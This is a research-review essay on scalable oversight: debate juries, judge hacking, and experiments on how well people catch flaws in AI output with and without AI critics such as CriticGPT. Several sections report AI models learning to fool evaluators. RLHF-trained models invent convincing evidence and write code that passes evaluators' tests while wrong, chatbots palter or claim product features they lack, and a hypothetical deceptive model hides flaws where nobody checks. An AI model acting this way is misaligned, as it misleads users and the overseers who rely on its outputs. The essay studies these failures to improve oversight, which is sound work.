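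If all the jurors are wrong about the same 25% of questions, a jury of any size still errs on 25%. Most real juries fall somewhere between this case and one where the jurors' errors are unrelated. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's averaged error, relative to that of a single judge, as (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, where K is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With five judges, this is 20% if their errors are unrelated and 60% if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more judges could never bring that 60% below 50%. In *SLMJury*'s tests, the best panel of three AI models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

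People can make the same errors for many reasons. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that when one side in a debate used an argument designed to exploit a bias, human judges chose that side 62% of the time.

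Shared errors are worse when someone can choose the question. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a quarter of true claims, and a dishonest critic who knows which ones attacks a sound answer that rests on ten claims. If the judge's errors are scattered at random, there is a 94% chance that the judge would get at least one of the ten wrong, and the critic only has to steer the debate to that claim. Five jurors with independent errors, deciding by majority vote, would reduce the chance to about 66%, still far above their 10% error rate on a claim picked at random.

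Training can unintentionally teach models to make errors that judges miss, because it rewards those errors. This is called judge hacking. The 25% error rate that researchers measured before training may then be a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* observed judge hacking with a model as judge and reduced it by adding an opponent.

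Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed how judges can be fooled in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. If most jurors share a bias, majority voting preserves it and adding jurors doesn't help. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that average accuracy is the wrong standard, because a jury has to judge correctly even the worst claim that a debater can steer it to.

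A diverse jury helps only if the jurors' blind spots differ on the claims that matter. Five people from different countries may still misread the same statistical argument. Voudouris and colleagues left open how to choose jurors, whether they should discuss the case, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to include AI models. Carro and colleagues later tested some of these choices and found that discussion helped panels of AI judges only when the panels were diverse.

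### Letting the critic overrule some human answers

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes changing the debate instead of the jury. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to 1% of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

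It is hard to decide which questions the 1% error rate should cover. If it covers the questions people normally face, trained debaters could steer every debate to strange questions within that 1%, so people would be wrong in every debate despite being right 99% of the time in ordinary life. If it covers the questions that come up in debates between trained models, researchers can at least see those questions, but they would still be assuming that people answer 99% of them correctly.

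A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite problem. The questions relevant to one dispute are a tiny fraction of all the questions people could face, so Bob could mark every relevant one, and then an honest Alice could hardly win. The same commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of them. Another was to raise the permitted share until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly. Developers would then learn how much protection they can have while keeping the system useful, but not how much they need.

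### Counting the mistakes people make while checking

Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes and describe each check with two quantities. Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, every incorrect check lets the claim pass, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

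The person accepts a claim if it passes enough checks in a row and rejects it after a single failure. Multiplying the bounds for each round gives the number of checks needed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with that many checks, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below the chosen limit, however the model adapts its answers.

The conference schedule has 50 requirements. If the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a single conflict passes 98% of the time, so q is 0.98. If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly, it takes 150 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. But if each of the organiser's mistakes leads to a rejection, a good schedule passes all 150 checks only 22% of the time, so it would be better to check each of the 50 requirements once.

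The method works much better when each check is likely to catch an error. For example, a quick random test of whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches any wrong result at least half the time. With q at 0.5 and the same organiser, five checks are enough, and a correct result passes all of them about 95% of the time. By contrast, an argument with one bad step in 1,000 needs about 3,000 random checks, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

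Random selection also prevents a dishonest model from choosing the question. The organiser can still follow up on suspicious entries, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. If half of the checks in the schedule example are follow-ups, the total rises to about 300 checks.

The weak point is c, which has to hold for every answer the model might give, including one written to confuse the person. If a model can present two overlapping sessions in a way that the organiser always misreads, c is zero and the bound becomes 100%, which guarantees nothing. Measuring c with honest answers wouldn't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues leave the two numbers to be justified in each application, and their simulations use a second AI model as the checker, so they don't estimate how reliable people are.

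### Knowledge that doesn't come as an argument

All of these replies require the critic to turn its knowledge into claims that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from reasoning step by step from knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data. Debate is designed for the first kind. An experienced physicist may sense that an approach to a problem will get messy because similar approaches have before. The physicist may be right to be 90% confident and still have no argument that a layperson could follow to the same conclusion. Any such argument might be so long that the physicist couldn't reliably find errors in it either, which is one way obfuscated arguments arise.

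A critic trained on millions of programs could be in the same position. It may recognise that a function is probably insecure because it resembles many insecure ones, without being able to identify the flaw. The critique–discrimination gap that Saunders and colleagues measured is consistent with this, though a gap could also mean that the critic is just bad at explaining. If the critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, training could also teach it to invent a specific flaw, since that may be more persuasive than honestly reporting that the code is probably insecure.

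Prover–estimator debate helps a little, because Bob can express a hunch as a probability without explaining it. But the final reward depends on a person's answer, so Bob is penalized if he rightly doubts a claim that people wrongly believe.

Barnes and Christiano suggest that people may have to trust what models learn from data instead of verifying each conclusion in a debate. They point to research on "learning the prior", where the goal is for people to evaluate the general assumptions behind a model's judgements. A simpler option is to record how often a critic's unexplained warnings turn out to be right. A good record could justify acting on the warnings in similar cases, but it is little evidence of how the critic will perform on new kinds of tasks, or of whether it behaves well only while people can check it.

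### When the criticism is as hard to judge as the answer

Sometimes the critic can state the flaw in one sentence and the judge still can't confirm it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond. The system may have enough information to work out that the diamond is gone. But if people train it to answer questions, they will reward it for saying what the picture shows. Training may therefore produce a system that reports what people would believe instead of what its own information indicates.

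A critic that says "the diamond is gone" doesn't solve this, because the judge sees a diamond in the picture and the true criticism seems false. More debate helps only if it leads to something the judge can check independently, such as a second sensor that the thief couldn't reach.

Other criticisms are hard to judge because they concern the whole answer. In Barnes and Christiano's early debates, a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to dispute one claim, but none was false. The researchers fixed this by letting debaters argue about which answer the claims support when taken together. That works for a short list of claims. But if a research plan contains hundreds of reasonable choices, whether they add up to a good plan may be the question the judge needed help with in the first place.

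The judge must also be able to use a correct objection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes to Irving and Askell (2019) the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) shows what can happen below that level. It examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge was wrong because it made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not make use of this.

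## Experiments on people checking AI output without a critic

A critic is useful only if it points out flaws that people would otherwise miss. How many they miss depends largely on what someone needs in order to notice the flaw:

| Type of flaw | Example | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | A program fails its tests, or an answer contradicts itself | Careful reading |
| Silent defect | A program passes its tests but gets the total wrong when there is a refund | Thinking of the right test |
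| Error that needs expertise | A program has a security hole that only an experienced programmer would recognise | Knowledge of the subject |
| Omission | A chatbot praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk | Information that isn't in the answer |
| Deliberate deception | A model hides a flaw where it expects nobody to look | Checking in places the model did not expect |

These types overlap. Finding a silent defect may also take expertise, and a deceptive model could use any of the other four.

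### Visible errors and the cues people use instead of checking

People usually catch an error when something draws their attention to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. When the agent's program failed its automatic tests and a comment explained why, participants readily saw that it was faulty.

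Prose doesn't come with automatic tests, and people can miss errors in it even when they are easy to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators graded the answers that four chatbots gave to 23 questions. In one question, a traveller who could only go in mid-May asked for a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom. The chatbot Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that most trees have finished flowering by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced suggestions like these, and they tended to treat extra detail as a strength even when it was unrequested.

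The evaluators relied instead on length, formal structure and the number of references. Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights and Le Chat used 386, but Gemini's information wasn't proportionally better. Answers with more references often seemed more credible, even if the sources were irrelevant or the links didn't work. The evaluators also confused the grading criteria, for example by treating shallow answers as less correct. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no UNESCO charter on AI education but then speculated about what had changed, and none of the evaluators objected.

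Readers can see in seconds that an answer has ten references, but opening them takes much longer. Judging an answer by its length and references makes some sense with human authors, who usually have to do some work to write a long, well-referenced answer, but a language model can produce one with almost no effort.

We can't tell from Oliveira and colleagues' experiment how often these cues mislead people, because they didn't calculate a catch rate and all three evaluators belonged to the research team. But the evaluators missed errors even though they knew the experiment's purpose, so ordinary users may well miss more.

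### Explanations people give for their choices

Asking evaluators to explain a rating doesn't reliably show how they arrived at it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair, as they would when providing data for RLHF. In four cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, with a request to justify it.

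Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

In 42 cases, participants justified their supposed choice with details from the swapped answer. In 69, their reasons matched their original pick, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". So people clearly defended a choice they hadn't made in about a fifth of the cases, far fewer than the 91% of swaps they failed to report.

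The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong. A real annotation platform would record the original click, and it often keeps both answers on screen, which might make a swap easier to notice. But many of the original preferences were probably weak, because participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A developer who collects written reasons to check that evaluators are reading carefully could therefore get plausible reasons from people who barely compared the answers.

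### Where people lose track of a silent defect

Each participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's program had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic tests but was wrong. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a gym member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Someone could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

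The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. They traced how far the participant got in each one:

| Stage reached | Attempts | Attempts that failed before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a program with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 |
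| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Nearly every participant made two attempts.

The largest drop is from attempts in which participants checked something to attempts in which they checked something relevant. In 23 attempts, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they tested a specific risk, but the wrong one. In the refund task, for example, testing a cancelled charge would have seemed sensible but revealed nothing.

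In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never saw evidence of the defect. A critic that pointed out the defect could have helped in all 34. It might have helped less in the other nine, where participants had the evidence but either misread it or failed to fix the program.

When participants produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 attempts (86%). This gives some support to the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding one. But most of these participants had thought of a relevant test themselves, so they probably understood the task better than someone who gets the same evidence from a critic.

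The 39% is also an average over six defects that varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 attempts. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Participants fixed that error in only one of 12 attempts. A different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

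Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on programs whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made additional checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of attempts, but they were better at recognising the defect. Practice or suspicion may explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap.

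People's suspicion after a visible failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had received one correct program in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that supervising better models could be harder in one respect, because if visible failures become rare, people will have fewer reminders to look for silent ones.

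### Errors that need expertise

More experienced programmers caught more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less experienced participants weren't less confident to the same degree, so they had no obvious reason to ask for help.

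Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on a narrower task, judging whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches that point, such as that an account balance isn't negative. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

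At those rates, checking is more accurate than accepting everything only if fewer than about 65% of the assertions are correct. If 90% of the assertions were correct, the programmers would judge about 72% of them all correctly.

Plain-language explanations of the assertions made no overall difference. But a critique of what is wrong with an assertion gives the programmer something different to check.

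### Outputs trained to win approval

The flaws in these coding experiments didn't come from training models against human judgement. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such training by having people evaluate small models on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

In the first experiment, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. The model argued for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. In the second experiment, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

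The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One had learned from human evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. The catch rates below are for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF | Change in human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
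| Reading, task-specific reward | 59% | 35% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 53% | 30% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 70% | 52% | +14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, but the models' true accuracy barely increased. On the reading questions, evaluators caught fewer wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin. They weren't putting in less effort after RLHF, since they still used the full three minutes and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

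In a pilot for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

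The bugs that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found make this experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They matter less for what people can detect, because real evaluators did approve wrong answers. But training can push a model that sees only the start of a passage to invent evidence, so its answers may have been unusually misleading. The results still illustrate that the rate at which people catch wrong answers before training can be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

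### What an answer leaves out

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when a chatbot advised shoppers. The paper uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech made without regard for the truth. One form is paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

In one case, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three models had one. The third was the cheapest, but the chatbot had no information about its filter. Before RLHF, the chatbot recommended the cheaper of the two models with a HEPA filter. Afterwards, it recommended the third as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the filter type was unknown.

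After RLHF, when the chatbot had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 85% of cases, up from 21%. When it had information showing that the feature was missing, it made the same claim in 68% of cases, up from 12%. More than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. They also report that paltering rose by 58% and unverified claims by 56%.

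These measurements depended heavily on AI models. The models being tested came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, in which a larger language model played the customer and gave the feedback used to train them. Another model, o3-mini, identified the misleading language.

*RLHS* (2025) tested 200 people, who asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Then buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Half used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF, and half used one trained on feedback that simulated customers gave after finding out more about what they had bought.

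| | Ordinary RLHF | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they didn't show which chatbot was misleading people. Reading more carefully would have helped participants little, because they couldn't see the product details. To catch an omission like this, a critic would need access to those details and a way to show them to the judge.

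People also disagree about what counts as misleading. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether chatbot answers contained paltering or other misleading language, with ten people judging each case. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.11 for paltering and no more than 0.18 for any category. They saw only the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, so they often could not know what the answer had left out.

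In a follow-up, 300 people saw the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning, and they agreed with the judge 89% to 96% of the time. The reasoning may have helped them notice things they would have missed. But they may have just gone along with the verdicts, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdicts probably influenced them.

### Deliberate deception

None of these experiments gave a model the task of deceiving the person checking its work. The best-known estimate of how well people detect lies comes from research on people lying to other people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

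If 80% of statements were true, judges this accurate would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 80% if they believed every statement.

The figure applies only partly to written AI output. The judges in the lie-detection studies had to decide in real time, without special training or aids, and often had little evidence beyond how the speaker looked and sounded. Someone checking a program can reread it, look up the functions it uses and run it, which should make detection easier. The judges also had to work out whether the speaker believed a statement. Sincerity matters less when checking a program, because a security hole makes it insecure whether the model put it there deliberately or by mistake.

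Other differences favour the deceiver. Written text has no voice or facial expression that might give a lie away. A human liar also gets limited practice on any particular judge, whereas training can reward a model for thousands of outputs that evaluators wrongly approved.

A deceptive model could also choose the flaw that people are most likely to miss, which in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was the timetable error rather than the refund error.

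## Experiments that gave people a critic's written comments

A critic might have pointed out the silent defects that programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Two experiments at OpenAI tested how much a critic's written comments help, one with summaries in 2022 and one with computer programs in 2024.

### Eight critiques of a summary

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise what a text says about a particular topic, such as a city's measures against the coronavirus. They also trained the models to criticise these summaries by imitating critiques written by people. Their best model both wrote and criticised summaries, and its training did not reward it for persuading a judge.

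In the experiment, hired labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. They had no time limit. For each question, there were three summaries:

- one by the model
- one by a person who tried to write a good summary
- one by the same person, who deliberately made it misleading in a way that was hard to notice

One labeller reviewed each summary alone, and another reviewed it with up to eight critiques from the model. The critiques came with the model's estimates of how helpful they were, and labellers could copy one into their list with a click.

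Some of the model's critiques were substantial. One summary claimed that a city was using a Navy medical ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and the model pointed out that this wasn't in the article. Other critiques were trivial. All five critiques of a summary about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights were about the spelling of "principals".

Labellers who worked alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, and those with critiques found something in 78%. Labellers with critiques also gave these summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. In an earlier trial, labellers listed 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were about missing information, but labellers also found more of the serious ones.

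### Why the researchers planted flaws

These numbers don't show that the labellers judged the summaries better. Someone who believes whatever the critic writes will also list more flaws and give lower ratings, even when the summary is fine. Labellers left about 85% of the critiques they used unedited, which may have been because the critiques were good or because the labellers accepted them without checking.

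The misleading summaries helped to distinguish between these explanations, because their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. The writers later checked whether the labellers had found that flaw, and whether the other flaws the labellers listed were real.

| Misleading summaries | Labellers alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
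| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws listed per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. The increase from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. People found more of the planted flaws with the critic's help, and the share of valid criticisms did not fall, so the critic did not merely persuade them of false criticisms.

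But the labellers also listed about 70% more invalid flaws per summary, because their lists were longer. If a single accepted criticism were enough to reject an output, these extra invalid flaws could cause more false alarms. Saunders and colleagues couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, because they had no reliable way to tell which summaries were sound. Even with eight critiques, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

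Saunders and colleagues had first asked labellers to compare summaries, a task closer to RLHF. They used the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made labellers significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. They then switched to listing flaws, the task behind their better-known results, partly because they expected it to be the easiest task on which to measure an effect.

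OpenAI acknowledged that people don't find summarisation difficult, so the critic had little room to help. Critiques could therefore matter more on harder tasks, but they might also be worse and harder to check.

### Measuring what a model leaves unsaid

Saunders and colleagues also measured the critique–discrimination gap. To put generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability produces:

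- **Generating:** the model gives one answer.
- **Discriminating:** the model gives two answers to the same question, and the researchers keep the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the model gives two answers and criticises each. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious criticism.

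Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives two independent answers to each of 100 questions. On average, both answers are right for 36 questions and both are wrong for 16, so the choice between them matters only for the remaining 48. Suppose the model scores the right answer higher in 42 of these, and a person who reads its critiques picks the right answer in 36.

| How the answer is chosen | Right answers out of 100 |
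|---|---|
| Take a single answer | 60 |
| Choose between two using critiques | 36 + 36 = 72 |
| Choose between two using the model's scores | 36 + 42 = 78 |
| Always choose a right answer if there is one | 36 + 48 = 84 |

The generator–discriminator gap is 18 points, so the model can recognise many of its own bad answers. The generator–critique gap is 12 points, so showing people the critiques helps them choose. The remaining six points are the critique–discrimination gap, which means that the model's scores contain information about which answers are bad that its critiques don't convey to people.

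The critique–discrimination gap can also be negative. One of the tasks was adding two six-digit numbers. The critic had to name a wrong digit and give the correct one, and a program that knew the answer replaced the human judge. A critic can guess freely in this set-up, because the program rejects every criticism of a correct sum. Suppose the critic finds the wrong digit in 40 of the 48 incorrect sums. Tossing a coin for the other eight would get four more right on average, for a total of 44. That is two more than the model got right using its scores, so the gap would be −2 points.

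In the experiments, the gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a list of logical conditions holds. It was negative for addition, alphabetising words and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the perfect checker explained the negative results.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But they also became better at telling good summaries from bad ones, so the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same. Showing a person eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but apparently didn't close it.

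A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw but doesn't mention it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have flaws. It could then score a summary correctly without having found anything wrong with it.

A small gap isn't necessarily reassuring either, because the model's scores can be a poor measure of what it can find. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

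Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques could replace its direct scores in training. They paired honest summaries with misleading ones and tried to pick out the honest summary in each pair. Accuracy improved when they generated more critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful, but it levelled off below the accuracy of the model's direct scores. A simple debate with one answer and one critique might therefore have been no better than ordinary RLHF on this task. One possible reason is that the model rated petty criticisms as more helpful than serious ones.

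### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using programs that ChatGPT had written for real requests, whereas Saunders and colleagues' critic only imitated human critiques.

Contractors first added subtle bugs to these programs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and let them see the critic's comments on the altered program. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

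The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The known bug also limits how far training can reward critiques that are merely persuasive, because the contractor can see whether the critic found it. It helps less with the critique's other claims, which the contractor has to check without a reference.

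McAleese and colleagues also added a search that lets developers choose the balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones:

1. The critic has to quote part of the program and comment on it. It writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these in four ways, each time quoting another part of the program. The search repeats this step three times, keeping the best two each time, which brings the total to 28 critiques.
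4. The search picks the critique with the highest value of r + λn, where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each one.

If a critique with two comments has a score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7, a bonus (λ) of 0.05 per comment puts the short critique ahead, 1.10 to 0.95. A bonus of 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.7 to 1.4. Developers can adjust λ without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value would produce the best training data. In their main results, CriticGPT made about four comments per critique.

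CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" function made three objections. It correctly warned about startswith(), but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading and that it printed error messages. The critique concluded that "these issues must be addressed", although McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious the last two were. A judge without a background in security would have to work out that only the warning about startswith() identified a serious hole.

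### More bugs found, and more invented

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs, and other contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some of the code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

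Planted bugs gave CriticGPT an advantage because it had trained on similar ones. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. A person had already caught all of these errors during ordinary RLHF, so they were easier for people to find than the planted bugs. The test therefore couldn't show how CriticGPT handles natural errors that people overlook, where a critic is most useful.

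Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments but less often added any. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They had fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the critiques people wrote alone. So the contractors contributed mainly by filtering out bad comments, not by finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

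This filtering didn't clearly change overall preferences. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to those of unaided people in 60% of comparisons, which is too close to CriticGPT's 63% to tell them apart.

Starting from the critic's text may also influence what people believe. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts in subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident and their labels were closer to the model's. Testing the model against those labels would have overestimated its accuracy. Similarly, a contractor who keeps one of CriticGPT's comments may have verified it or just found it plausible.

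Asking people for their reasons might not show which is the case. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI system's suggestions for their writing. Those who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote brief, vague approvals, and some repeated the system's reasoning. Students who rejected a suggestion because of a faulty inference usually identified the fault, but students paid less attention to invented facts.

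Judges who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique of it. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, closer together than the original reviewers' scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, and the scores may have been closer because the critique was right.

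### Problems in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, unlike those in the critic's training. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers that another contractor had rated flawless.

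The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers without that selection, so we can't conclude that the critic made people four times as good at finding problems. Suppose the critic flags 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If people confirm 24% of the flags, they find 60 problems, which is also how many they would expect to find by re-rating all 1,000 answers unaided. The critic would have saved them three quarters of the reviewing but found them no extra problems. If it had flagged 500 answers and people had confirmed flags at the same rate, they would have found 120 problems, or twice as many.

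The contractors in the 24% group had also read an argument against the answer, which may have alerted them to a real problem or convinced them of one that didn't exist. Unlike the misleading summaries, these answers had no planted flaws against which to check the contractors' judgements. Researchers could separate the effect of the critique from the effect of selection by taking only flagged answers, showing reviewers the critique for a random half, and having experts check the verdicts.

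In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues knew the right answer. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help them choose.

This early critic did not use the search and wrote only one critique of each solution, whereas ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to problems this hard. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this imbalance explained the result, and a critic with more attempts might have done better. The result is still worrying, because this critic failed on tasks at the limit of what the generator can do, which is where people most need help.

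### Criticising the criticism

If people struggle to judge a critique, another critic could criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging becomes easier with each added level of critique. Each critique compares two earlier attempts at a question and then gives its own answer, unlike CriticGPT's critiques. A critique of critiques compares two of these critiques and also ends with an answer.

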